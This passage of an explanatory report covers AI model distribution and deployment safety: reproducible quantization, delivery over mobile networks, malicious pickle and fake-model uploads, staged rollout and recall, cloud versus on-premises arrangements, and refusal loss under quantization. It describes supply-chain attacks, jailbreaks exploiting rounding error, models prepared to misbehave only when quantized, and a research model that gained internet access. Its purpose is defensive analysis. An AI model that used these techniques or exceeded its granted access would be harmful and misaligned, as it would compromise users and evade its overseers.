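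A sceptical user could repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether publishers provide enough information to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded collections of GGUF files, a popular format for running quantized models on ordinary computers, 198 contained weights. None of the 198 recorded all the inputs, and all lacked a complete record of the build environment, which includes the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

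Arithmetic settings matter because some builds of the quantization software compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one step and round once, while others also round after the multiplication. This tiny difference can change which scale factor the quantizer uses for a group of weights, and so the numbers it stores. A mismatch between two people's files therefore does not prove tampering.

The score of zero makes the situation look worse than it is. A user willing to guess the settings can reproduce at least three of the 198 files. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four collections. Once they supplied the missing arithmetic setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor. Switching off the one-step calculation removed the differences between two types of processor in a controlled comparison, and it worsened perplexity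 by only 0.06%. Publishers could therefore easily make most new builds checkable by recording a few settings. An exact match would show only that the quantizer had not tampered with the model, so a matching file could still be malicious if the original weights were.

### Three routes through a mobile network

A phone usually downloads a model like any other file, but mobile operators have other options. A mobile network has a *control plane*, which carries the signalling that connects phones and switches them between masts, and a *user plane*, which carries calls, web pages and other content. In its report TR 104 051, the European telecoms standards body ETSI (2025) compares sending a model through either plane or through a hybrid of the two.

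All three routes start with a decision to send a model. The parties then set up keys, which the sender uses to keep the model secret, make tampering detectable and stop an attacker from resending an old message. The phone checks the model before using it. The table shows where the routes differ. In it, "model server" means the machine that supplies the model, which may be outside the operator's network.

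| | Control plane | User plane | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the keys | The phone's existing signalling keys | Keys tied to conditions of use | Keys set up through signalling |
| Who protects the model | Operator's core network | Model server | Model server |
| Path to the phone | Signalling | Ordinary data | Usually ordinary data |
| Confirmation of success | Yes | None in ETSI's sequence | Yes, through signalling |
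| Main weakness | Large models crowd out signalling | Operator cannot inspect or control the model | More parties must cooperate |

On the control-plane route, the model server passes the model to the core network over a secure channel. The core network then protects it with keys derived from those that already secure the phone's signalling. This gives the operator full control, but the model's owner has to trust the operator. The route also uses a channel that phones need to stay connected. ETSI sets no size limit, but signalling messages are normally small, and Google's smallest Gemma 4 model takes about a gigabyte even in its phone format.

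The user plane can carry files of that size, and the model server can encrypt them all the way to the phone. ETSI objects that the operator then has no control over a model that may affect its service. If a badly made model delays the switch from one mast to the next, customers will blame the operator for dropped calls. This objection is good for models that manage the network, but much weaker for the medicines assistant, which the operator has no reason to inspect.

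In the hybrid route, signalling sets up the keys and the user plane carries most of the data. The phone's home operator, the operator currently serving the phone and the model's owner share control over the keys. This looks like the best of the three routes for a large model that affects the network, though ETSI describes the design without reporting a trial. No route protects weights that someone copies from the phone after decryption.

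### Check again before loading

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before the software loads it into memory. The second check is useful because an attacker may need only a moment after the first to tamper with the model.

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrated an attack on model uploads to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models. Google's upload software put a customer's model in a storage area with a predictable name and did not check who owned that area, so an outsider could claim the name first, receive the model and replace it. In Hadad's tests, Google's service read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, and an automated program needed about 0.8 seconds to react. The replacement ran the attacker's code on the machine that served the model, even though the customer had made no mistake.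 Google completed its fix in a version released on 15 April 2026. A signature made before the upload and checked when the service loaded the file would have exposed the swap.

### Files that run code

The replacement file could run code because it was in the *pickle* format, which Python programs use to save objects. A pickle file can contain instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file, before anyone uses the model. Safer formats such as Safetensors store the model's numbers without such instructions.

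Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, scans uploads for dangerous pickle files, but some get through. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two that opened a connection to an attacker's machine. The hub's scanner worked from a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker could avoid detection by using a function not on the list. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*. A similar file appeared in March 2026, disguised as a Qwen2 language model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that the file was 10.2 KB and contained no weights. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and no scanner had flagged it.

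HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a larger case from that May, which banning pickle would not have stopped. A fake copy of an OpenAI model came with instructions to run a script, which stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. The fake reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers that number almost certainly inflated, because most of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that looked machine-generated. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. A check for OpenAI's signature would have been better evidence, but only for users who knew to expect one.

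### Bills of materials

When a hospital learns that a model is dangerous, it has to find out which of its systems contain that model. A *software bill of materials* is a list of the components in a product, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on what this list should include for AI. The elements fall into seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security, and performance.

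For each model, the list should give the name, version, producer, licence, hash and *lineage* (the earlier models it derives from). The entry for the nurses' app would name the 4-bit build and the earlier model it derives from. If the developer later finds a flaw in that earlier model, a search for its name would turn up the app, even though the app's files have different hashes.

The elements are voluntary, and the working group warns that a list alone does not secure anything. Organisations have to connect it to tools that track known weaknesses. None of the elements specifically covers the quantization settings that Liu and Tsai found missing, so a complete list could still describe a build that nobody can reproduce.

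### Staged rollout and rollback

A correctly signed build can still crash on half the phones, so distributors rarely send it to all of them at once. In a *staged rollout*, the developer might send it to 100 of the 10,000 phones, then to 1,000, then to the rest, pausing at each stage to check for problems.

The size of the first stage determines which faults the developer is likely to see. If a build crashes on a fraction *p* of phones, the chance that a random group of *n* phones includes at least one crash is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one phone in a hundred, this is 63% with 100 phones and 99% with 500. The first group should also include old and uncommon phones, because a fault that affects only one type of chip will not appear in a group without that chip.

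Each phone can run a *health check* after installing the build. The app loads the model, measures its memory use and speed, and tests it on questions with known answers, such as the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. If the check fails, the app returns to the previous build, which is called a *rollback*. The phone must keep the old build for this to work, so it needs storage for two.

Health checks are good at catching a damaged file or the wrong tokenizer, but they will probably miss a rare bad answer. Suppose the new build gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 questions, and nurses ask 20 questions a day on each of the first 100 phones. At 2,000 questions a day, the build will give one dangerous answer every five days on average. That answer won't crash the app, so the developer will hear about it only if a nurse notices and reports it.

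Attackers can also exploit rollback. The signature on last year's build is still valid, so an attacker could offer a phone a genuine old version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the distributor can send a signed minimum version number and have phones refuse anything older. If the developer wants to go back to older weights, it can release them again under a new number.

### How long a faulty version survives

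Suppose now that all 10,000 phones are running a faulty build when the developer releases a fix. Within a week, 90% install it. How many phones still have the faulty build after 7, 30 and 90 days depends on the remaining 1,000, so the example needs some assumptions:

- The fix is available to every phone from day 0, and it works.
- Of the 10,000 phones, 300 stay offline for more than 90 days.
- The other 700 late phones connect now and then, and after day 7 half of those still waiting install the fix each week.

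On day 7 there are 1,000 faulty phones. Day 30 is 23 days later, or about 3.29 weeks, so the number is

300 + 700 × 0.5^3.29 ≈ 372.

By day 90, nearly all of the 700 online phones have the fix, but the 300 offline phones still don't. The next table changes only the number of offline phones.

| Phones offline throughout | Faulty on day 7 | Faulty on day 30 | Faulty on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 192 | 100 |
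| 300 | 1,000 | 372 | 300 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 551 | 500 |

Phones that are out of reach soon make up most of those still faulty, and the first week's update rate is almost no help in predicting when they will update. For example, a developer who saw 90% of phones update in the first week, and expected 90% of the remainder to update each week after that, would wrongly predict fewer than one faulty phone by day 30.

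The nurses' app is designed to work offline, so nurses may still be using the faulty build on some of the 300 offline phones. If they use half of those phones and ask 20 questions a day on each, the faulty build will answer 270,000 questions in 90 days. A staged rollout of the fix would add to the delay, so the developer has to weigh the known fault against the risk that a rushed fix makes things worse.

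In the meantime, phones run different versions, so two nurses may get different answers to the same question. The app should record the build's hash with every answer so that staff can later work out which patients the faulty version affected.

### Withdrawing a model

If no fix exists, the developer may want to withdraw the model altogether. How well this works depends on where the copies are.

The developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes. Every request passes through those servers, so nobody can keep using it there. But every product that relies on the model also stops working, unless the developer can offer a replacement.

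On a managed phone, the distributor can license a model for a limited time. The app stores the weights encrypted, and some systems release the decryption key only after attestation. The app uses the weights only while it holds a valid licence, which it renews whenever it connects. To withdraw a build, the distributor stops renewing its licence. Even a phone that never reconnects will stop using the build when the licence expires.

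In the example, a 14-day licence would cut the number of phones still running the faulty build on day 30 from 372 to zero. But on day 14, 650 phones would still lack the fix, 300 because they were offline and 350 because they were late to update, and their users would have no assistant. A 60-day licence would avoid the interruption for most of those users, but the faulty build could stay in use for two months. The right length depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than none, and for drug doses it probably is. Expiry also depends on the app enforcing it and the phone's clock being right, so it works much better against neglect than against an owner determined to get around it.

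No technical measure can reliably recall an unprotected file once people have copied it, so publishing open weights is practically irreversible. A hub can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded. After Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI model, HiddenLayer still advised everyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised and preferably wipe it.

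Warnings don't reach everyone either. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. Public code in 5,040 GitHub projects still referred to 3,757 (22.1%) of them. People had also made 419 models from the flagged ones. Only four of the 24 models derived from one popular sentiment-analysis model had moved to the safer Safetensors format. The researchers analysed recurring patterns in the code that used flagged models and found no sign that developers checked where the models came from.

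These numbers overstate the danger somewhat, because a mention in code does not prove that anybody ran the model, and the model mentioned most often was a test model from Hugging Face itself. The numbers still show that a public warning removes few of the references to a model.

Deleting a model can put its users at greater risk. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. For *Model Namespace Reuse*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned names and uploaded models under the old titles. Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still listed the originals, and deploying them now ran the researchers' code. Thousands of open-source projects also referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Google has scanned for such models daily since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. A hub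 could prevent this by never reassigning a name. Users can protect themselves by specifying the exact hash of the version they want, so that a deleted model produces an error instead of someone else's file.

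## When do developers let their strongest models leave their own servers?

Some developers run a model only on their own servers, and others let anyone download it. In between, some let another company run the model but keep some control through a contract. Developers of the strongest models extended such arrangements in 2026. In February, OpenAI agreed to supply the US military with models for classified work, but only through the cloud. In December, Anthropic allowed its Claude models to run in customers' own data centres for the first time, and OpenAI's models became available there too.

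### What the developer gives up at each step

The table starts with the arrangement that gives the developer the most control, and each later row adds to the losses in the rows above it. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Arrangement | Who runs inference | Where the machines are | What the developer newly gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
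| Developer's service on its own machines | Developer | Developer's data centre | Nothing |
| Developer's service on rented machines (Claude Platform on AWS) | Anthropic | Cloud company's data centre | Custody of the hardware |
| Cloud company's service (Claude in Amazon Bedrock) | AWS | AWS's data centre | Running the model and, unless the contract provides otherwise, seeing the requests |
| Cloud company's service in a customer's building (Claude in AWS AI Factories) | AWS | Customer's data centre | Any say over who works in the building |
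| Open weights (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Anyone | Anywhere | Everything except what training put into the weights |

Developers accept these losses because some customers cannot use the model otherwise. Banks, hospitals and government bodies often have to keep certain data on their own premises, so a company that sells access to a closed model cannot serve them unless the model runs there too. These companies also face competition from open-weight models. Сизов (2026) points out in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that companies increasingly run such models on their own hardware, and that a local version of Claude lets Anthropic reach data centres where a closed model could not otherwise run.

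### One cloud account, two operators

A hospital with an AWS account can buy Claude in two ways, both billed through AWS. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares them. With Claude Platform, Anthropic runs inference and AWS checks the customer's identity. With Bedrock, AWS's service for models from many developers, AWS runs inference.

For the hospital, the main difference is who handles patient records. On Claude Platform, Anthropic processes prompts and answers under its own data terms, and AWS processes only billing and identity information. On Bedrock, AWS is the processor. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that want AWS to be the only processor or that need a service ready for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. AWS's guide describes Claude Platform slightly differently, calling both companies independent data processors. The hospital should clarify this before entering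 any patient data.

Even when AWS bills the customer, Anthropic may process requests and store data outside AWS if the customer created the Claude Platform workspace before 18 September 2026. Customers can restrict inference to a particular geography, but they have to specify it for each request.

Anthropic notes that customers can use both services and switch to one when the other fails. This improves reliability, but it could cause the same problem as Android's "prefer on device" mode, which sends a request to the cloud when the phone cannot answer. If a hospital chose Bedrock to keep its records from Anthropic, switching automatically would send those records to Anthropic when Bedrock went down. The hospital would need a strict rule that sensitive requests may go only to Bedrock, even if they go unanswered.

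New features usually reach Claude Platform on the day Anthropic launches them on its own service, whereas Bedrock follows a separate release schedule. Bedrock customers might therefore have to wait longer for a new model version that fixes a fault.

### Conditions on the strongest Claude models

For every Claude model on Bedrock before June 2026, prompts and answers stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Many companies had approved Bedrock in their security reviews because of that guarantee.

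Anthropic changed the terms when it released two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. To use either on Bedrock, a customer had to let AWS send prompts and answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS explained that keeping the data lets Anthropic detect patterns of misuse that a single exchange does not reveal. For example, somebody planning an attack might ask for one harmless-looking step a day, and a classifier that examines each request separately would probably allow them all.

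This removed much of customers' reason for choosing Bedrock. The rule changed with Fable 5.1 in September, when Amazon's own staff took over the review. AWS keeps the prompts and answers in its own systems for up to 30 days and does not have to share them with Anthropic, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of AWS's announcement. Another programme lets eligible customers use Fable while their data stays in a cloud environment they control.

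Anthropic therefore stopped insisting on seeing the traffic itself and accepted that its partner, Amazon, would monitor it. The customer has to trust one fewer company, but Anthropic now depends on Amazon's reviewers to recognise misuse of a model they did not build.

Anthropic also offers the restricted version of its strongest model widely outside its own servers, but limits the full version to a much smaller group. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with its full cyber and biology capabilities retained, and offers it only with limited access. Fable 5.1 is available to all AWS customers, and AWS added it to its separate cloud for US government work on the same day (AWS, 2026).

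### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI treated keeping the model in the cloud as one of the safeguards in its agreement with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026, describes terms for using OpenAI's models in the department's classified systems. OpenAI named three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

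Several protections are meant to enforce these limits. The department gets the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI does not put them on edge devices. OpenAI runs and can update the safety stack, including the classifiers, and does not supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it.

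OpenAI and the department added terms on surveillance, which OpenAI published on 2 March. They prohibit the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services under this agreement, so they would need a new one.

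The cloud-only rule does little to prevent surveillance, because software in a data centre is well suited to searching millions of records. OpenAI seems to accept this. It cites the cloud when explaining why the department cannot use its models for autonomous weapons, but for mass surveillance it cites only the safety stack, the contract, the law and its own staff.

### Does an autonomous weapon need the model on board?

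OpenAI's argument about weapons is short: the agreement covers only the cloud, and fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* supplies the reasoning behind the second claim. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A fully autonomous weapon has to make its own decisions in real time.
2. On a battlefield, it cannot rely on a connection to a data centre, because the enemy can easily cut it.
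3. The model that makes the decisions must therefore be inside the weapon, which is an edge device.
4. OpenAI does not allow its models on edge devices, so they cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

The conclusion follows if the claim about the connection is true of every such weapon. It is true of a weapon that has to keep choosing targets after the enemy jams its radio. But a weapon can also choose targets without a person's approval while it is connected, then fly home or wait if it loses the connection.

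Delay doesn't rule this out either. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and a model in a data centre takes three seconds to answer. The drone covers 60 metres while it waits, so the model cannot steer it around a tree. But the model can still choose which of several vehicles to attack when they are three kilometres away, because the drone needs 150 seconds to reach them and a three-second delay hardly matters. A small program on board can do the steering while the large model stays in the cloud.

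Anthropic made a similar objection when it rejected negotiators' proposal to keep its models in the cloud. According to Hvylya, which relays reporting by The Atlantic, Anthropic argued that the line between cloud and edge in modern military systems was "less a wall and more of a gradient", and gave battlefield drones as an example. OpenAI accepted a very similar arrangement hours after Anthropic's refusal. Shoker makes a broader criticism in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, arguing that people and machines share authority throughout a military operation and that the trigger is the part of the weapon that depends least on AI. On this view, a model that finds and ranks targets is already part of the weapon, wherever it runs.

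If placement does not settle the matter, more depends on the contract, and its wording is weaker than OpenAI's summary. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. *A Deal With Far-Reaching Implications*, in Developments Today, cites critics who note that the department's directive on autonomous weapons asks for appropriate levels of human judgment without defining "appropriate". The directive also permits semi-autonomous systems in which a person approves a category of target in advance rather than each attack.

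OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the department cannot escape the limits by loosening its own rules later. The published wording only partly supports this, because it cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause about human control refers to undated law and policy. Other parts of the contract may address this, but in March neither OpenAI nor the government would release the full text, according to *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

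OpenAI also points to other protections, including its classifiers and staff. The classifiers would help if the purpose were clear from the request, but a request to rank the vehicles in a set of photographs looks the same whether an officer or a drone receives the answer. OpenAI's staff are better able to notice the difference, if the department tells them what is connected to the model.

The cloud-only rule therefore doesn't prove what OpenAI says it does, but it is still worth having. It rules out weapons that carry the model, including those that keep choosing targets after losing contact. It also gives OpenAI a way to enforce the other terms, because OpenAI could stop answering the department's requests if the department broke the contract. A copy inside a weapon would keep working after the contract ended.

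The latest terms on OpenAI's page are dated 2 March. The department also planned a working group with the leading AI companies and cloud providers. OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

### Claude and OpenAI models in customers' buildings

On 2 December 2026 Amazon announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. An AI Factory is a section of Amazon's cloud that AWS installs in a customer's building. The customer provides space, power and cooling, and AWS supplies the processors, storage and software. Installation takes about three to six months once the site is ready. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) names a Turkish bank, Akbank, and two Brazilian companies, Forlex and Petrobras, among the organisations interested in using Claude this way.

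Customers can choose among Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the stronger Fable models are available only in a limited number of regions. OpenAI also offers its models on the same on-premises machines. AWS advertises that both companies' models run inference entirely inside the customer's data centre. *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the selection of models varies by country.

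The customer owns the building that houses an AI Factory, but AWS says only its own personnel may operate the machines. The customer can ask for local staff of a particular nationality or with a security clearance. Unlike the hospital's IT department, which can log in to its basement server and copy the weights, the customer has no account on the machines. Amazon also says its latest hardware, Nitro v7, prevents even AWS staff from accessing customers' data.

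An AI Factory also stays connected to AWS. Customers manage it through an ordinary AWS cloud region, although prompts and answers remain in the building unless the customer links other services. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes a way to run it without an outside connection. The connection is a drawback for customers that want independence, but it lets the suppliers deliver a corrected model.

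Google has gone further, offering its Gemini models since August 2025 on Google Distributed Cloud, hardware on the customer's premises. One version has no connection to the internet or to Google, so somebody has to bring updates to the machine, and Google cannot switch off the model remotely.

Anthropic's reasons for allowing this are only partly public. Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic" but does not explain what they are. Сизов reports that Amazon has also called Nitro v7 one of the reasons for Anthropic's decision. AWS says it works with the developers of closed models to validate the models before offering them in AI Factories. Cornelißen looked for an independent test of the claim that no operator can access the data and found none.

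The offer's design gives some indication of the requirements. Every site uses AWS's hardware, AWS's staff and a connection to an AWS region, and the suppliers decide which models each country may have. These look like hard admission rules, in the terms of the earlier scoring example. Anthropic may well have insisted on some of them, but Amazon may have had its own reasons, since it sells the hardware and the staff's time. An outsider cannot tell whether the requirements would stop a determined thief with months of access to the building.

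Fable 5.1 on Bedrock is subject to review by Amazon's staff, but AI Factories are designed so that nobody at Amazon can read the prompts. Either AI Factory customers who use Fable accept some form of review, or Anthropic has decided it doesn't need it.

AI Factories also make the word "cloud" less useful as a safeguard. An AI Factory is a cloud service because the provider owns and operates it, but it can be on a customer's premises. If the Department of War installed one on a military base, it would be unclear whether the models there still counted as "cloud-only". Who runs the safety stack would matter more. OpenAI runs it under the February agreement, whereas AWS runs inference in an AI Factory. A military agreement therefore needs to specify the operator as well as the location.

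An AI Factory is probably too large for the hospital, because Amazon designed it for organisations that can house a whole cluster of processors. A bigger hospital group could use one, and could then give a much better answer to patients who ask whether outsiders see their records. But it would still depend on its suppliers. If Anthropic withdrew a model, or the US government banned its export, the group would own machines it could not use as planned. Cornelißen concludes that an organisation worried about this has to consider open-weight models.

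### What safety frameworks require of partners

Developers of the strongest models publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. These rules matter more when a model leaves the developer's servers, because a partner's security may be weaker.

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required the company to document how models that needed stricter protection would meet its standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The policy rightly made Anthropic responsible for showing this before a model was moved there. But Anthropic could keep the document internal, and customers would then have to take its word, much as they do with Amazon's statement about AI Factories.

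Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends stronger security for models whose capabilities would let a thief do more harm with the weights. Applied consistently, this would require the same protection for a model in a customer's building as in Google's own. That protection is harder to provide at a customer's site, particularly on a machine that Google cannot contact.

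OpenAI now reviews a model each time before giving more people access to it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The review before staff use is valuable because a model can cause trouble long before any customer sees it. For example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

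These stages mark who may use the model, but it can move to another operator later. Suppose OpenAI releases a model on its own service in March and AWS begins offering it in customers' buildings in September. A safety case from March might rely on OpenAI's classifiers, its ability to suspend accounts and its security guards. Any of these might be missing in the new environment, so OpenAI would have to revise the safety case even though the weights had not changed. A rule like Anthropic's from 2025 would cover this case if it applied to every new partner, not just the first release.

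### Protection in the weights themselves

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no partner to supervise, and anyone can run the model without a safety stack. The only protections certain to come with every copy are any the developer built into the model before release.

To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

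The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro still gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor, compared with 57.5 without the removal, so it kept about five-sixths of the improvement. This is not very surprising, because breaking into a computer system takes much the same skills as writing and repairing software, and Moonshot could hardly remove those from a model it wants programmers to use.

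Anthropic instead protects Fable with a filter. When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, the service sent harmful prompts to an older model, Opus 4.8. If it blocked a request partway through a conversation, Opus took over from that point. Anthropic can adjust the filter if it proves too strict or too lax, and can give trusted researchers access to Mythos. But the filter works only while somebody runs it, so Anthropic needs an operator it trusts at every site where Fable runs.

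Moonshot needs no such operator, and a user cannot disable the protection by deleting a classifier. But the reduction applies to everyone, including people who defend computer systems, and anyone with enough hardware can try to train the missing knowledge back in. Moonshot also had to decide, before it published the weights, how much material to remove. If the remaining ability proves too dangerous, Moonshot can remove more from its next model, but people who already have Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it.

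## Does a model stay equally safe when it is compressed or moved to other hardware?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. That training changes the weights, so one might expect every copy of a model to refuse as reliably as the original, but this is not always so. Suppose the medicines assistant refuses on its website to work out a lethal dose, and then gives one on a nurse's phone. There are three possible causes:

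- *Changed weights.* Quantization rounds the weights, pruning deletes some of them, and distillation trains a smaller set to imitate the original.
- *Changed arithmetic.* The weights are identical, but another chip or program does the calculations in a different order.
- *Changed surroundings.* The phone app has a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a shorter limit on the length of a conversation, or no filters.

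The developer needs to know which it is, because a missing filter is easy to restore, whereas damaged weights require a new build.

### How rounding can flip a refusal

To store a weight *w* in 4 bits, the simplest method divides it by a scale factor *S* and rounds to the nearest whole number from −8 to 7. To use the weight, the software multiplies that whole number by *S* again. (The general formula, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, set out, also has an offset, which is zero here.) With *S* = 0.1, four invented weights change as follows:

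| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.26 | −0.37 | −0.53 |
| Stored whole number | 6 | 3 | −4 | −5 |
| Value after rounding | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Error | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

No error is larger than 0.04, and the four errors add up to zero. Suppose these weights determine whether the model refuses a request. The model turns each request into four numbers, multiplies each by its weight, and refuses if the sum is above zero.

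| Request and its four numbers | Total, original weights | Total, rounded weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous (3, 1, 1, 1) | 1.28 | 1.20 | Refuses both times |
| Dangerous but disguised (2, 0, 2, 1) | 0.01 | −0.10 | Stops refusing |
| Harmless but alarming (0, 2, 0, 1) | −0.01 | 0.10 | Starts refusing |

For the disguised request, the original total is 2 × 0.64 − 2 × 0.37 − 0.53 = 0.01, and the rounded total is 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10. Weights 1 and 3 count double for this request, and rounding happened to lower both, so the errors no longer cancel. The total for the openly dangerous request was so far above zero that an error of similar size did not bring it below zero.

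A real model has billions of weights in dozens of layers, and each layer adds rounding error to the output of the layer before. Huang and colleagues note that these errors usually cancel in ordinary use, but argue that an attacker's wording can push in the same direction as the errors and make them grow. Attackers also look for requests near the boundary. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, and it succeeds if it moves the total even slightly below zero.

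This also explains why a compressed model can seem as good as the original. Quality tests average over thousands of words, and the model predicts most of them confidently enough that small errors don't change its choice. But a refusal depends mainly on the first few words of the answer, because a model that has begun with "Sure, here is" tends to continue complying.

Pruning has a similar weakness, according to Huang and colleagues. Common methods delete the weights that are smallest or that contribute least to predicting text, and refusing requests is a tiny part of predicting text. A distilled model learns only what its training examples contain. If they include few dangerous requests, it is unlikely to learn to refuse them, so the developer should test it as a new model.

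Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, that a compressed model may do ordinary tasks equally well and still be less secure, because compression is designed to keep task errors low, not to protect properties such as resistance to jailbreaks. They call a change in a security property *security drift* and stress that security can improve or worsen. Their formula takes the absolute value of the change, so it measures the size of the drift but omits its direction, which matters most for a deployment policy. Their argument means that safety results for one build do not automatically carry over to another, but experiments are needed to find out how often they fail to.

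### Refusals before and after compression

In the most detailed recent comparison, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six open-weight models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. The study covered up to seven GGUF versions of each model, and most models also had versions in two other 4-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to determine how to round the weights. This made 51 combinations of model and precision. Kadadekar gave each one the same harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, along with tests of jailbreaks, truthfulness, bias and answer quality.

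In nine builds, refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality improved or dropped by no more than 2 points. A tenth build narrowly missed the quality limit. Quality is the BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer. The table shows seven of the ten builds.

| Build | Bits | Change in refusals (points) | Change in quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
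| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 4 | −68.2 | +8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | 4 | −61.8 | +8.3 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 4 | −55.5 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 4 | −22.7 | −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | 4 | −15.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GGUF | 3 | −13.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GGUF | 2 | −12.3 | +2.4 |

A developer who tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved all seven. The 8-point rise is odd, since rounding discards information and should not improve a model. It suggests that the quality score is imprecise, which is another reason not to rely on it.

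Most of the damage was in the AWQ and GPTQ builds. Seven of the 11 refused less often while keeping their quality, and two more got worse on both. Refusals in the GGUF builds at 4, 5, 6 and 8 bits moved by less than 3 points in either direction, though Kadadekar's full set of checks still rejected one of the six 4-bit GGUF builds. A policy that allows "4-bit builds" therefore covers both builds that refuse almost as often as the original and builds that have lost most of their refusals.

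These figures depend on how one counts refusals. Software can search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", or a second language model can judge each answer. The two methods differed by 65 points for one Mistral build, so an experiment that uses only one of them could be badly wrong. Both methods show the large losses. With the second model as judge, the biggest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Claude Sonnet 4 rejudged 11,470 of the answers and all ten builds stayed on the list, but no human checked the labels.

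Kadadekar also looked inside the models for a warning sign, with little success. Earlier research had found that models represent refusal as a direction in their internal values. This direction barely moved in any of the quantized builds examined, including those that had stopped refusing. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but in safe and unsafe builds alike. For now, developers have to ask a build dangerous questions to find out whether it still refuses them.

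*Q-resafe* (2025) also found losses in safety with every quantization method it tested, and larger losses at lower precision. Some of the methods train the model further while quantizing it, so the experiments varied the training data. One set contained harmful instructions with harmful answers, another had ten examples that rewarded obedience but contained nothing harmful, and a third had only ordinary, useful tasks. A developer who uses a method that trains the model therefore has to vet the data as well as the software. Earlier work that Kadadekar cites shows that someone can also prepare a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave only once quantized.

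### Why some studies find almost no loss

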